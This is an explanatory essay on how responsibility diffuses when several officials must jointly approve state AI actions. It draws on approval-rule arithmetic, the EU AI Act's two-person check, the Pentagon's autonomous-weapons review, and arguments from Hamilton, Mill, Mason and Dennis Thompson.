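# Diffusion of responsibility when several officials jointly authorize state AI actions

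## What joint authorization of a state AI action is

Joint authorization is a requirement that two or more officials approve an action before a person or machine carries it out. For example, a tax authority might use an AI system that can trace a person's assets and send freezing orders to banks. An official instructs it to freeze the accounts of a shopkeeper he suspects of hiding income, which would leave her unable to pay her rent. The system assembles the file and drafts the order, but the authority's rules allow the order to go out only after the head of enforcement and a lawyer from another branch have both approved it.

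Such a rule catches ordinary mistakes, such as confusing two people with the same name. Banks and public treasuries use a similar arrangement for payments, the four-eyes principle, which requires at least two people to handle or approve a transaction. Abuse, an official's use of state power for an unlawful or illegitimate end, is worse than an honest mistake. Suppose the head of enforcement wants to freeze the shopkeeper's accounts because she gives money to an opposition newspaper. The lawyer can stop the order by refusing to approve it. If he approves it, out of loyalty or because he did not read the file, two officials have authorized the order and each can later blame the other. Alexander Hamilton objected in 1788 that shared executive power hides who is to blame, and his objection also applies to the freezing order. Shared approval may make abuse harder to commit, or it may only make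 abuse harder to attribute, which means establishing afterward who did what and who should answer for it.

### How many must agree

Under a unanimity rule, the action goes ahead only if every approver agrees, so that each holds a veto. Under a majority rule, it goes ahead if more than half of them agree. Under an any-one rule, a single approval out of several is enough. All three fit one scheme: *n* officials have a vote, the action needs *k* approvals, and it therefore takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals to stop it. With three officials the numbers are these:

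| Rule | Approvals needed | Refusals that stop the action |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 3 | 1 |
| Majority | 2 | 2 |
| Any-one | 1 | 3 |

The middle column shows how many people a would-be abuser has to win over, or one more than he needs if he holds a vote himself. The right-hand column shows how many honest officials it takes to stop him. Unanimity looks best on both counts, but it also lets one person block a lawful action. An official could abuse that veto by, for example, refusing to let the authority freeze a friend's accounts.

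With two approvers, majority and unanimity are the same rule, because more than half of two is two. Strictly speaking, the any-one rule is not joint authorization, since one signature suffices. It belongs in the comparison because several officials share the power to act, and because an exception clause can bring a unanimity rule much closer to it.

### Order and rank

Approval is simultaneous when each official decides without knowing what the others have decided. Two officials who sign hours apart still decide simultaneously if neither has seen the other's answer. Approval is sequential when the file passes from one official to the next and each later official sees the earlier signatures. A lawyer who opens a file that the head of enforcement has already signed knows, unlike one who opens an unsigned file, that his own answer will settle the matter. He also knows whom he would be contradicting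 if he refused.

The officials involved may also differ in authority. Co-equal approvers each have a vote that counts under the rule. An adviser gives an opinion that the decision-maker may ignore. A checker confirms a particular fact, such as that the name on the order matches the name in the file, and may have no authority to refuse on other grounds. If the tax authority's lawyer may only confirm that the form is complete, he has to pass a complete form even when he knows the motive behind it is improper. Two approvers with equal votes can also have only one independent vote between them, for instance if one decides on the other's promotion.

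A recent American rule shows that consultation can look like shared approval. In September 2026 the Department of Homeland Security revised Directive 139-08, its internal policy on AI. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the department's chief AI officer may now waive any requirement of the directive, including its list of prohibited uses, so long as the exception stays within law, regulation and governmentwide policy. The officer has to coordinate with relevant officials and document the reasons, but the waiver power belongs to the officer, so under the definition above this is authorization by one official with advisers. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties organisation, complained in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that the officer can lift a prohibition with no independent review by the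 privacy or civil rights offices, no notice to Congress and no expiry date.

### Who is pivotal

An official is pivotal if a different choice by that official would have changed the outcome, given what the others did. Suppose the tax authority adds an auditor to its two approvers and moves to a majority rule. The head of enforcement and the lawyer approve the freeze, the auditor refuses, and the order goes out by two votes to one. The head of enforcement and the lawyer are each pivotal, because the order would have failed if either had refused. The auditor is not pivotal, because the order would still have gone out if she had approved.

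If all three officials approve, removing any one approval still leaves a majority of two. None of the three is pivotal, although the order went out only because officials voted for it. Each can truthfully tell an investigator, "It would have happened without me." Under a unanimity rule, all three would be pivotal and none could use that excuse. In general, an official is pivotal exactly when *k* − 1 of the others approve.

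Whether an official is pivotal depends on how everyone votes, so an official who decides at the same time as others often cannot know whether she is pivotal when she signs. Pivotality also doesn't indicate motive, because a lawyer deceived by a forged file can be just as pivotal as one who knows everything.

### Four things "responsible" can mean

That last case shows that "responsible" can mean four different things. The lawyer with the forged file is causally responsible because he helped to cause the freeze. He does not seem to deserve moral blame, provided that he read the file with reasonable care, because he had no way of knowing it was forged. The head of enforcement, who forged it, does deserve moral blame. Legal liability depends on what the statutes allow a court to do, and a court may order the tax authority to pay damages while neither official pays anything. The minister had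 never heard of the shopkeeper, but she is responsible in the sense of being answerable to the public, and now has to explain the affair to parliament and the press.

Official documents mix these senses. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, covers AI in defence and intelligence. One of its principles is that "Commanders, directors, and heads of agencies shall remain responsible and accountable" for protecting civil liberties when their organisations use AI. This makes these officials answerable because of the office they hold, but it does not settle who caused a given violation or who deserves blame for it. It also does not make anyone liable, because under a standard closing clause the memorandum creates no right enforceable in court against the United States or its officers.

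Diffusion of responsibility is the weakening of each person's felt or assigned responsibility because others share in the decision. Felt responsibility affects how closely the lawyer examines the file before the signature. A court, a superior or the public assigns responsibility afterwards, when deciding whom to hold to account. An official may feel little responsibility and still receive the full blame. At the extreme there is a responsibility gap, an outcome for which no individual meets the conditions of responsibility. Anyone who claims that there is such a gap has to say which sense of responsibility they mean, since the state may owe the shopkeeper compensation even when no individual official deserves blame.

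### The European two-person check

The European Union's AI Act has a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, which means picking a person out at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a camera feed with a database. Article 14(5), in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires safeguards that keep the user of such a system from acting on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. This is a unanimity rule, at least for confirming the match. "Separately" seems to rule out a single check that two people sign, but Article 14(5) leaves open whether the second person may see the first person's answer.

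The legislators required two people because an incorrect match can have serious consequences, according to the recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The rule is therefore meant to prevent misidentification. The same recital allows both people to come from a single organisation, and one of them may be the system's operator. Suppose a ministry wants to find out who attended a protest, and the system correctly identifies a woman in the crowd. Once two trained people confirm the match, the ministry has complied with Article 14(5). Other laws may well forbid what the ministry does next, but the two-person rule does not cover it, because the two people only check the identification and do not approve the action that follows.

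The exception is also wide. The requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where Union or national law treats it as disproportionate. In these fields, a match can lead directly to arrest or removal. The exception depends on such a law, but a national legislature can pass one.

The rule also does not bind anyone yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, kept the two-person requirement but postponed the obligations for this class of high-risk system. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the obligations moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same new date.

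### The Pentagon's three signatures

In the American example, officials jointly authorize whole weapon systems rather than single decisions about a person. Directive 3000.09 is the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes a two-stage senior review in addition to the ordinary weapons review. Each stage requires unanimous approval from three officials with different jobs. Before formal development of a covered system, the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the under secretary for research and engineering must approve it. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

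The deputy secretary of defense may waive the review in case of "urgent military need", so authorization requires either all three officials or, when the need is urgent, the deputy secretary alone. Human Rights Watch (2023) counted the waiver among the directive's significant loopholes. The arrangement guards against abuse less well than three vetoes would, since a determined administration needs only one cooperative official and an argument that the need is urgent. However, the waiver might make responsibility easier to attribute, if the public ever learns of it, because one identifiable person makes the decision.

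DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) lists several systems that fall outside the review, including operator-supervised defences against sudden or saturation attacks on bases. According to Human Rights Watch, a department spokesperson acknowledged in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed to go through the review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that after the 2023 revision, officials repeatedly declined to tell reporters which weapons had been or would be subject to it. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether a weapon received three approvals, received a waiver, or was found not to need the review. The cause is secrecy rather than the number of signatures, and secrecy could shield a single approver just as well.

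The directive's future is unsettled. The White House memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and annual reviews after that. The three-signature review is in the January 2023 version, which was still the latest when Liang (2026) reported on Congress's plans that summer in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a defence bill that would write the existing review into law and require autonomous systems to keep records of target selection data and logic. The House committee's version was less detailed and left more to the Pentagon.

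### What changes when the system carries out the order

Two-person rules are much older than AI, but they deserve another look because an AI system may carry out the order itself. Thirty years ago, a tax authority freezing a shop's accounts needed a clerk to find them, someone to type the order, someone to deliver it and perhaps an inspector to visit the shop. None had a formal veto, but any of them could refuse, stall, ask for the instruction in writing or call a newspaper. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) develops this point for the gravest kind of abuse. People who seize or hold power illegitimately have always needed soldiers and civil servants to cooperate, and AI that can do those jobs would let a small group manage without them.

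Suppose, as a rough illustration, that an abusive order needs the cooperation of eight people, and each independently has a one-in-five chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83 percent. If software that never refuses replaces six of them, leaving only the two formal approvers, the chance falls to 1 − 0.8², or 36 percent. Assuming independence overstates the protection under the old arrangement, since subordinates influence one another and superiors can replace those who refuse, but removing the six people still reduces it. The written rule is unchanged, but the two approvers it names are now the only people who can refuse. How carefully a second reviewer examines an automated recommendation therefore matters far more than it did when six other people would also handle the order.

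Software could in principle refuse as well, if its makers build refusals in. The American government has been trying to keep suppliers from having that power. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed his department in January 2026 to require that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, Liang reports, and the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic after it rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The June memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system on which their missions depend. A respectable argument for this policy is that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how a state defends itself. But the policy leaves it to the approvers inside the government to refuse.

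Automation could also make attribution either harder or easier. Replacing the clerk and the inspector with software leaves fewer people who can testify about what the head of enforcement wanted. But software can log every instruction and approval with a time and a name, which most paper offices did not do. Such a log would show that the lawyer approved the freeze at 4:10 in the afternoon, but not whether he knew why his colleague wanted it.

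### Prevention and concealment

Joint authorization can prevent abuse, because the abuser has to find accomplices or careless colleagues and sometimes fails or does not try. It can also conceal abuse, because when one does get through, investigators and the public have more trouble establishing whose act it was. The two effects are compatible, since concealment applies only to abuses that were not prevented, but people often argue as though only one of them could be real.

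In a hypothetical example, officials attempt 100 abusive freezes. With a single approver who is always the abuser, all 100 go through, and investigators later identify the culprit in 90. With two approvers, 40 go through, and investigators can say who was to blame in only 20. Joint authorization prevents 60 abuses but doubles the number for which investigators can't assign blame, from 10 to 20. Which effect matters more depends partly on whether officials who expect to escape blame attempt more than 100 abusive freezes.

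## Hamilton's argument that a plural executive hides blame

Alexander Hamilton published *The Federalist 70* on 15 March 1788, while New Yorkers were debating whether to ratify the proposed federal Constitution. The Constitution gave executive power to one president, but some critics wanted several executives, or a council whose agreement the president would need. Hamilton replied mostly that one person acts with more speed and vigour than several. Another of his objections, which does not depend on speed, was that a plural executive "tends to conceal faults, and destroy responsibility".

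Others had made the point before Hamilton. James Wilson of Pennsylvania told the Constitutional Convention on 4 June 1787 that a council "oftener serves to cover, than prevent malpractices", according to James Madison's notes, printed in *Records of the Federal Convention*. On 7 September, Gouverneur Morris said that a president who persuaded his council to agree to his wrong measures would gain its protection for them, according to the extract from Madison's notes in *The 1787 Constitutional Convention* (2017). Councillors who had agreed would presumably be defending themselves as well as the president.

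Hamilton attacks two forms of plurality. In one, two or more magistrates hold equal authority, like the two consuls of ancient Rome. In the other, one magistrate appears to hold the power but needs the cooperation of a council, as governors did in several American states. He thinks quarrels and delay are mainly a problem with equal magistrates, but concealment is just as bad with a council. *Notes of Rufus King in the Federal Convention of 1787* records Hugh Williamson of North Carolina going further and seeing no true difference between a single executive with a council and an executive of three or more people. Either form is joint authorization only if an official cannot act without the others' consent. Hamilton counted New Jersey among the states with a single executive because he believed its governor could ignore his council.

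### The argument in seven premises

The argument starts from two kinds of responsibility. An official is responsible to censure when the public can withdraw its trust from him, which for an elected official may mean losing office. He is responsible to punishment when a court can penalize him. Set out in steps, Hamilton's argument is this:

1. Officials far more often do things that make them unworthy of trust than things for which a court could punish them, so censure is the more important restraint.
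2. Censure restrains an official only if the public can tell that he is the one who deserves it.
3. When several people share executive power, outsiders cannot see what each of them did.
4. Each can shift the blame to the others with a plausible story, whether true or false.
5. Few citizens will take the trouble to investigate, or put up with the unpopularity of doing so, and officials who collude can defeat those who try.
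6. Even when it is clear that someone mismanaged things, the people involved may have played such different parts that nobody can say whose fault the result was.
7. Censure that falls on several people weighs less on each of them.

If these premises hold, a plural executive deprives the people of what Hamilton considers their two greatest safeguards against unfaithful officials. The first is public opinion, which restrains officials less because several people share the blame and because nobody is sure who deserves it. The second is the chance to discover misconduct clearly enough to remove or punish the official.

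### Testing the premises

Hamilton acknowledged that Premise 1 fits elected officials best. Voters cannot dismiss the head of enforcement or the lawyer who froze the shopkeeper's accounts. They can vote against the government, and a minister worried about losing votes may discipline both officials, so public censure reaches them indirectly if at all. Punishment therefore matters more for appointed approvers than in his argument, particularly since abuse is often illegal. But courts will still miss a good deal of abuse, because a freeze that two officials ordered for political reasons may look lawful on paper.

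Premise 2 leaves out a cruder kind of censure: voters who cannot tell whether the governor or the council made a bad appointment can vote all of them out. This would restrain officials without anyone having to identify who was at fault. But it is unfair to a councillor who objected, and it gives every member a reason to help hide what any one of them did.

Premises 3 and 5 concern secrecy, and they largely fail if the state publishes every approval with a signature. A citizen could then quickly check one of the excuses Hamilton imagines, "I was overruled by my council," against the signed votes. Where officials keep approvals secret, as the Pentagon has done with its reviews of autonomous weapons, the excuse works as well as it did in 1788. Publication helps least against collusion. If the head of enforcement and the lawyer agree beforehand on an innocent reason for the freeze, the published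 record will correctly show that both approved it but give a false reason.

Premise 4 concerns mutual accusation, which depends only partly on secrecy. The essay's one American example comes from New York, where the governor and a council shared the power to appoint officials. After some scandalous appointments, the governor blamed the councillors, the councillors blamed his nominations, and the public could not tell whose influence had been decisive. A signed record would have shown who nominated each person and who consented, but not who had put pressure on whom. Hamilton names no appointment or official, so a reader cannot check the story from the essay.

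Hamilton's example also assumes, without defending it, that a bad measure has one "real author". If the governor knowingly nominated an unfit man and the councillors knowingly consented, all of them are to blame, and the public doesn't need to find out whose idea it was. The accusations may even help investigators, because officials who blame each other reveal facts that a lone official would keep to himself. Officials obstruct an investigation more by colluding than by accusing each other.

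Premise 6 is weaker for joint authorization than for government as a whole, because each approver took the same identifiable action. But a signature does not show what the approver knew, and one approver may have deceived another.

Premise 7 does not depend on secrecy. Even if everyone knows that three officials approved an abusive order, each may receive only a third of the anger that one official would have received alone. Hamilton assumes that a group divides a fixed amount of censure among its members, but he gives no evidence for this. The public could instead blame each official fully, and which of the two happens is an empirical question.

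### Bentham and Mill on boards

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill distinguishes between rules that Hamilton's argument had treated alike. He holds that as a general rule each executive task should belong to one person, because dividing responsibility always weakens it. When an act requires several officials to concur, however, each still has a real responsibility, as an accomplice has for a crime. None of them can say that he did not do it, and a court may punish each as severely as if he had acted alone. Mill thinks it is much worse for a board to decide by majority behind closed doors, and he quotes the philosopher and legal reformer Jeremy Bentham's remark that "Boards are screens". Responsibility on such a board is "a mere name", because outsiders almost never learn how any member voted.

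Counting the possible votes supports the distinction. Suppose three officials vote in secret and an abusive order goes out. Under a majority rule, four combinations of votes could have produced it: all three approved, or one of the three possible pairs did. If each official claims to have voted no, at least two of them are lying, but the public cannot tell which ones. Under a unanimity rule, only one combination is possible, so the order itself proves that all three approved, even if nobody publishes the votes.

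Under the unanimity rule, therefore, an official can use the excuse "I was overruled" only for an action that the others blocked, not for one that went ahead. An official who approved a bad order can still use another excuse from Hamilton's essay, that the council was too divided to agree on anything better, because the order may have been the best compromise available. And if someone can bypass the rule, as the deputy secretary of defense can with the Pentagon's three signatures, the fact that an action went ahead doesn't prove that every official approved it.

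Mill agrees that public opinion punishes people less when they share the blame, and he adds that they also feel almost absolved when colleagues whose duty was to object failed to do so, and even more when those colleagues formally agreed. Hamilton describes officials who know what they did and hope that nobody finds out, whereas Mill's officials may not feel that they did much wrong. A lawyer who feels covered by his colleague's signature might therefore add his own quite openly.

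Mill proposed giving one person the decision and putting the advisers' opinions on record. His model was the council of the Governor-General in British India. Each member had to give an opinion, and when members disagreed they recorded their reasons. The majority usually decided, but the Governor-General could overrule even a unanimous council if he recorded his own reasons. Parliament could call for these records. Mill concluded that the chief was individually responsible for every act of the government, while each adviser was responsible for his advice.

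Mill was not a neutral witness, since he had spent most of his career at the East India Company, and the chapter cites no case in which the council's papers exposed wrongdoing. Parliament in London could call for the papers, but that did not make them available to the Indians whom the council governed. Mill's arrangement also makes attribution easier by giving up the veto, the part of joint authorization that could have prevented abuse. A Governor-General set on an abusive act could carry it out over every objection, and the record would only help others blame him later.

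### Mason's council and the Massachusetts register

George Mason, a Virginia delegate who refused to sign the Constitution, wanted more than one person in the executive. A draft speech in *Records of the Federal Convention*, probably from 4 June 1787, proposes three executives, one each from the northern, middle and southern states, partly to check "dangerous and ambitious men". The Convention voted seven states to three for a single executive that day, and Mason turned to the idea of a council. *George Mason's Council* (Chervinsky 2016) reports that he objected when a committee's report of 6 August contained no council, voted for a privy council on 31 August, and moved for an executive council on 7 September. Benjamin Franklin supported him, saying that a council would check a bad president and be a relief to a good one, but *The 1787 Constitutional Convention* lists only three states in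 favour of the motion.

*George Mason's Objections to the Constitution of Government formed by the Convention*, written that autumn, described the six-member council Mason had wanted, with two members from each of the same three regions. The House of Representatives, voting by states, would have appointed them, and they would have had the same terms and rotation as senators. Without such a council, he warned, "minions and favorites" would direct the president, or he would become a tool of the Senate, or the heads of the great departments would form a council of their own. Mason feared the last outcome most, because the department heads might join in oppressive measures to shelter themselves and prevent an inquiry into their misconduct.

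Mason shares the worry about concealment but draws the opposite conclusion. The case for a single executive compares a council with a president who decides alone in full public view, and Mason doubted that any president would decide alone. If a president without a formal council would rely on favourites whose advice nobody records, getting rid of the council may hide more than it reveals. Hamilton could answer that the president would still be answerable for whatever his favourites talked him into. That is a good answer about the president, but the favourites would still escape blame.

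The two men were also arguing about slightly different institutions. The *Objections* describe a council that would supply "information and advice" but do not give it a veto. If the president could have ignored the council's advice, Mason's proposal would not have been joint authorization.

The Massachusetts constitution of 1780 already required the governor to get a council's consent before appointing a judge or paying money out of the treasury. It also provided a way to find out who had agreed to what. Under the article reproduced in FindLaw's *Massachusetts Constitution Pt. 2, Ch. II, § 3, Art. 5* (current as of January 2025), the members present must sign a register of the council's resolutions and advice, and any council member may enter an opinion against the majority. Either house of the legislature may call for the register at any time.

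A signature in this register shows by itself only that a member was present, so a member who disliked a resolution and wrote nothing looks the same as one who supported it. New Hampshire's version is stricter. According to 50 Constitutions' *Article 64. Secretary to Record Proceedings of Council*, the members who sign are those "agreeing thereto", and a member who enters a contrary opinion gives reasons. An investigator could therefore tell from the signatures who had approved each resolution.

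Hamilton wrote eight years after Massachusetts adopted its constitution, but his essay does not mention the register. The register is the obvious reply to premises 3 and 5, and modern rules for signed approvals use the same idea, but it has limits. The Massachusetts article opens it to the legislature rather than the public, so a legislature friendly to the governor can leave it closed. The register records what the council resolved, so it would not have settled New York's quarrel over whose influence lay behind a bad appointment. It also does not stop people from blaming each of nine signatories less than they would blame one.

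### Sharing one decision and dividing many

A government can also have several executives without requiring them to agree on anything. In *The Unbundled Executive*, Berry and Gersen (2008) argue that the classic case against plural executives confuses the number of executives with how they hold power. Authority is concurrent when all the executives have a say over the same decisions, and exclusive when each controls one field alone, such as war, education or agriculture. Mutual accusation is a problem of concurrent authority, since an elected executive who alone runs education policy cannot blame the war executive for problems in the schools.

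Berry and Gersen go further and claim that exclusive authority would make officials more accountable than a single president is. Voters have only one vote to judge everything a president does. If they will re-elect anyone who serves them well on two policies out of three, a president can favour an interest group on the third and keep her job. If three executives each controlled one policy, voters could remove whichever one had favoured the group.

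American states come fairly close to this arrangement. In 2002, 43 of them elected their attorney general, and the average state elected 6.7 executive officers. Berry and Gersen report from their own statistical analysis that some division of the executive moves policy toward what the public wants, but too much moves it away again. As the number of offices grows, voters have more trouble keeping track of who holds each one, and officials have more trouble coordinating. Calabresi and Terrell (2009), in *The Fatally Flawed Theory of the Unbundled Executive*, point out that even the states with executive councils elect one clear governor as head of the executive branch.

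Whoever is right about presidents, Berry and Gersen's proposal does not answer the objection that joint authorization hides blame. They concede that voters may struggle to assign credit or blame when several people share authority over a policy. They also rank officials among the least accountable if one institution appoints them with another's consent and they share their field with others. Their proposal would avoid this by giving each decision to one official. In the tax authority, that might mean giving the head of enforcement sole power over freezes and the lawyer sole power over prosecutions. Everyone would then know whom to blame for freezing the shopkeeper's accounts, but the lawyer could no longer stop the freeze.

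### The artful leader and the decemvirs

Hamilton also argues that shared power can lead to more abuse, as well as make the culprits harder to identify. This would matter even if the state published every approval. He says that executive power is more dangerous in the hands of a small group than in those of one man, because an "artful leader" who unites a few members in a common scheme gains the influence of all of them. A council is a safeguard only if it is too large for its members to combine easily. Hamilton adds that the public watches a lone ruler more closely and suspects him sooner.

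His example is the decemvirs. According to Roman tradition, Rome gave these ten men supreme power in 451 BC to write a code of laws, and a second board, led by Appius Claudius, refused to step down when its term ended. Hamilton says the ten together were more to be dreaded than any one of them would have been. People had suggested an American council of six to twelve members, and he thought even twelve could easily combine. In a speech that Berry and Gersen quote, Wilson had already warned the Convention of a tyranny as bad as that of the decemvirs or the thirty tyrants of Athens.

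The decemvirs are a poor test of joint authorization. In the traditional account, Rome had suspended its ordinary magistracies and the citizens' right of appeal, so nobody outside the board could check it. One man with the same powers would also have been dangerous, and the story does not show whether he would have been less dangerous than the board.

The general claim depends on how independently the councillors decide. Suppose a president needs the approval of a six-member council, and each councillor would approve half of his abusive schemes. If they decide independently, one scheme in 64 (about 1.6 percent) passes under a unanimity rule, and 22 in 64 (about 34 percent) pass under a majority rule, which requires four votes. If all six follow the president, every scheme passes under either rule. Hamilton assumes something close to this last case. In modern terms, approvers whose judgments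 are correlated add less protection than their number suggests.

His claim that a group is worse than one man also depends on the members having power of their own. Six regional politicians with their own followers might add a great deal to a president's strength, and Berry and Gersen agree that three like-minded executives acting together would seem at least as strong as one. The lawyer in the tax authority adds much less, because if he joins the scheme, the two officials can freeze only the accounts that the head of enforcement could have frozen alone under a single-signature rule. He does add the protection Morris described, because he now has his own reason to resist an inquiry.

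How much a council protects anyone therefore depends heavily on who chooses its members. Mason wanted the House to appoint the six members of his council from three regions, which would have made them harder for a president to unite. If the head of enforcement chooses which lawyer reviews his orders, he can look for one who will agree with him.

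## The problem of many hands in government

The quarrel over appointments in Hamilton's New York involved a governor and a few councillors, whereas dozens of people may draft, cost, check and approve a single policy in a modern ministry. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that so many officials contribute in so many ways to what a state does that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. He called this the problem of many hands. The text reprinted in his *Restoring Responsibility* says it is difficult "even in principle" to identify who is responsible, so complete records would not be enough.

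Thompson thought that the problem was real but that people gave up on it too early. He rejected two common answers because they assign blame regardless of what each official did.

### Blaming the top or the institution

A simple answer is the hierarchical model, which blames whoever stands highest in the chain of authority. Thompson connected it with the German sociologist Max Weber, according to Wikisum's *Thompson*, an archived set of graduate students' notes on the article. He objected that superiors control their subordinates only imperfectly, so the model blames them for things they did not do. It would put all the blame for the frozen accounts on the minister, who had never heard of the shopkeeper, and none on the head of enforcement who forged the file.

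Blaming the most senior official can also protect people lower down. Thompson pointed out in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) that when a leader publicly "takes responsibility", the leader typically suffers few consequences and the search for others who were responsible often stops. The minister could apologise to parliament while the head of enforcement keeps his post.

The opposite answer is to blame everyone involved equally, or to blame only the institution. Neither allows for degrees of responsibility. A lawyer who argued against the freeze for a week and lost the vote would be as guilty as the official who proposed it. Blaming the institution also doesn't spare individuals, because its members still suffer many of the consequences and have to carry out any reforms. Thompson accepts making an organisation pay compensation, but objects to holding only the organisation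 responsible.

Thompson illustrates the harm of not holding individuals responsible with the commission that investigated the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. Its members deliberately avoided blaming individuals, and one co-chair later explained that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". They wrote that agencies had failed to share information but did not name the officials who had failed to share it. Thompson argues that this also weakened their proposals for reform, because nobody can redesign an office without knowing who held it and what that person could have done differently.

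### The causal and volitional criteria

Thompson's alternative is personal responsibility. He sets two conditions, which Dobel quotes in *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity* (1988), a review of Thompson's later book on political ethics. An official is morally responsible for an outcome only if:

1. the official's acts or omissions are a cause of the outcome (the causal criterion), and
2. the official did not act in ignorance or under compulsion (the volitional criterion).

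An act counts as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Thompson calls this test "deliberately weak" because an official can meet it without being the main or last cause. Even a typist may meet it if nobody else could have typed the order. The volitional criterion therefore has to excuse most people who contributed innocently.

Under the but-for test, an official's vote causes an order only if the order would have failed without it. If three officials all approve an order under majority rule, the order would have passed without any one of their votes, so none of them meets the test. Philosophers have proposed other tests of causation for such cases.

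Whether an investigator can identify a responsible person also depends on how they describe the outcome. In Thompson's later example of an oil spill, perhaps no single person caused all the environmental damage, but investigators may well find the person who skipped a standard safety precaution. Similarly, investigators at the tax authority may easily identify who approved an order with no evidence in the file, even if they struggle to establish who caused the shopkeeper's bankruptcy.

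Among officials who meet both criteria, some are more responsible than others. According to Dobel, Thompson holds people less responsible if they fought a policy than if they pushed it, and more responsible if they had more knowledge or more power to act. But he does not treat responsibility as a fixed amount for the officials to divide. He says that degrees of fault need not correspond to shares of compensation the way they do in law. A third guilty approver therefore need not make the other two less guilty. Hamilton's claim that shared blame weighs less on each person described how the public behaves, whereas Thompson describes how it ought to judge.

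Thompson concedes that this approach has a limit. In a large disaster, the harm may exceed what the individuals can fairly be blamed for, even when all their faults are added together. In his later work, he therefore turns to designing offices so that specific people have a duty to prevent the next failure.

### When excuses reduce blame

Thompson tested his criteria on excuses that officials had used, asking when those excuses should be accepted. He borrowed the method from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who studied moral judgement through excuses. Some of the officials' excuses deny that the official caused the outcome, while others admit the act but deny that it was informed or free.

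**"Someone else would have done it."** This is often true in a bureaucracy, where most officials are replaceable. The lawyer might say that if he had refused to sign the freezing order, his superiors would have found another lawyer to sign it. Thompson accepts the excuse when the harm is fairly slight, or when the official can add that the replacement would have done worse. His example, according to Wikisum, is Kurt Gerstein, an SS officer who stayed in his post to keep someone worse out of it.

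But an official who says this is no longer denying that he caused harm. He is claiming that he chose the lesser evil, so he has to show that his staying in the post did some good. If the excuse worked without this, ten lawyers in the branch who would all have signed could each point to the other nine, and nobody would be to blame for an order that all ten were willing to approve.

Thompson accepts the excuse "It's not my job" from someone whose office really is remote from the decision, such as an archivist who stored the shopkeeper's file. An approver can rarely use it, because the rule made approval his job. A checker with a narrow task can use it more plausibly, although he could still have told someone about his suspicions. Dobel reports that Thompson expects even officials without power to try to persuade others to change a policy they know is harmful.

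An adviser can say "I only advised" and claim that the decision-maker's free choice broke the chain of causation. Lawyers call such a choice a *novus actus interveniens*, a new intervening act. Thompson does not accept this excuse automatically, because the adviser's blame depends on how much influence he had. If a minister reads six conflicting memos and chooses one, its author has a reasonable case. The excuse is much weaker for an adviser whose recommendations the minister always follows, or who decides which facts she sees.

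"I didn't know" excuses an official only if his ignorance is genuine and he did not arrange it himself. He also has to make reasonable inquiries and recognise how things commonly go wrong in an office. In his 2014 article, Thompson adds that an official can be responsible without having foreseen the particular misconduct of a particular subordinate. Some failures are so common that any competent official should expect them and take precautions. If the head of enforcement has twice sent over files with invented evidence, the lawyer cannot excuse himself by saying he did not know that the evidence in the third file was invented too.

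An official who says "I had no choice" because a superior pressured him is seldom excused completely, but the pressure may reduce his blame. An approver who signs because a colleague is holding his child hostage is much less to blame than one who signs because he wants a promotion. The official may also have helped to create the situation that later constrained him. Thompson thought that people should not really blame Abe Beame, the mayor of New York City during its fiscal crisis in the 1970s, for the measures he had to take. But Beame had earlier been the city's controller and budget director, so he deserved a large share of the blame for the accounting practices that had led to the crisis.

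Officials also remain responsible for their decisions after they change posts. If the lawyer in that example approves an abusive freeze and moves to another ministry a month later, he still has to answer for it.

### Dirty hands, machines and crumple zones

The problem of many hands is easy to confuse with dirty hands, a phrase the political philosopher Michael Walzer popularized in a 1973 article. An official has dirty hands when she does something morally wrong because she believes the public good requires it. A minister might order an unlawful search to stop a bombing. Everyone may know who gave the order, and the dispute is about whether she was right to give it and, if so, whether she is still guilty. Thompson complained that writers on such dilemmas imagined a leader who gathered the information and carried out the decision alone. The two problems arise together when a cabinet orders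 the search and each minister pleads necessity while pointing to the others.

Machines that learn raise a different problem. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the people who build or operate them may be unable to predict or control what they do, in which case nobody can fairly be held responsible for the result. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He thought that if such a weapon committed a war crime, it would be unfair to blame the programmers or the commander and senseless to punish the machine. That would be a responsibility gap in the strict sense. With many hands, by contrast, several people may meet the conditions of responsibility, and the difficulty is finding out which of them do.

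An official who approves a single freezing order knows what the software will do with it, so this gap hardly arises. The gap is more plausible when officials approve a whole system, as in the Pentagon's weapons review, and the system later does something none of them could have foreseen. Even then, they chose to put an unpredictable system into service, and an investigator can ask whether that choice was reckless.

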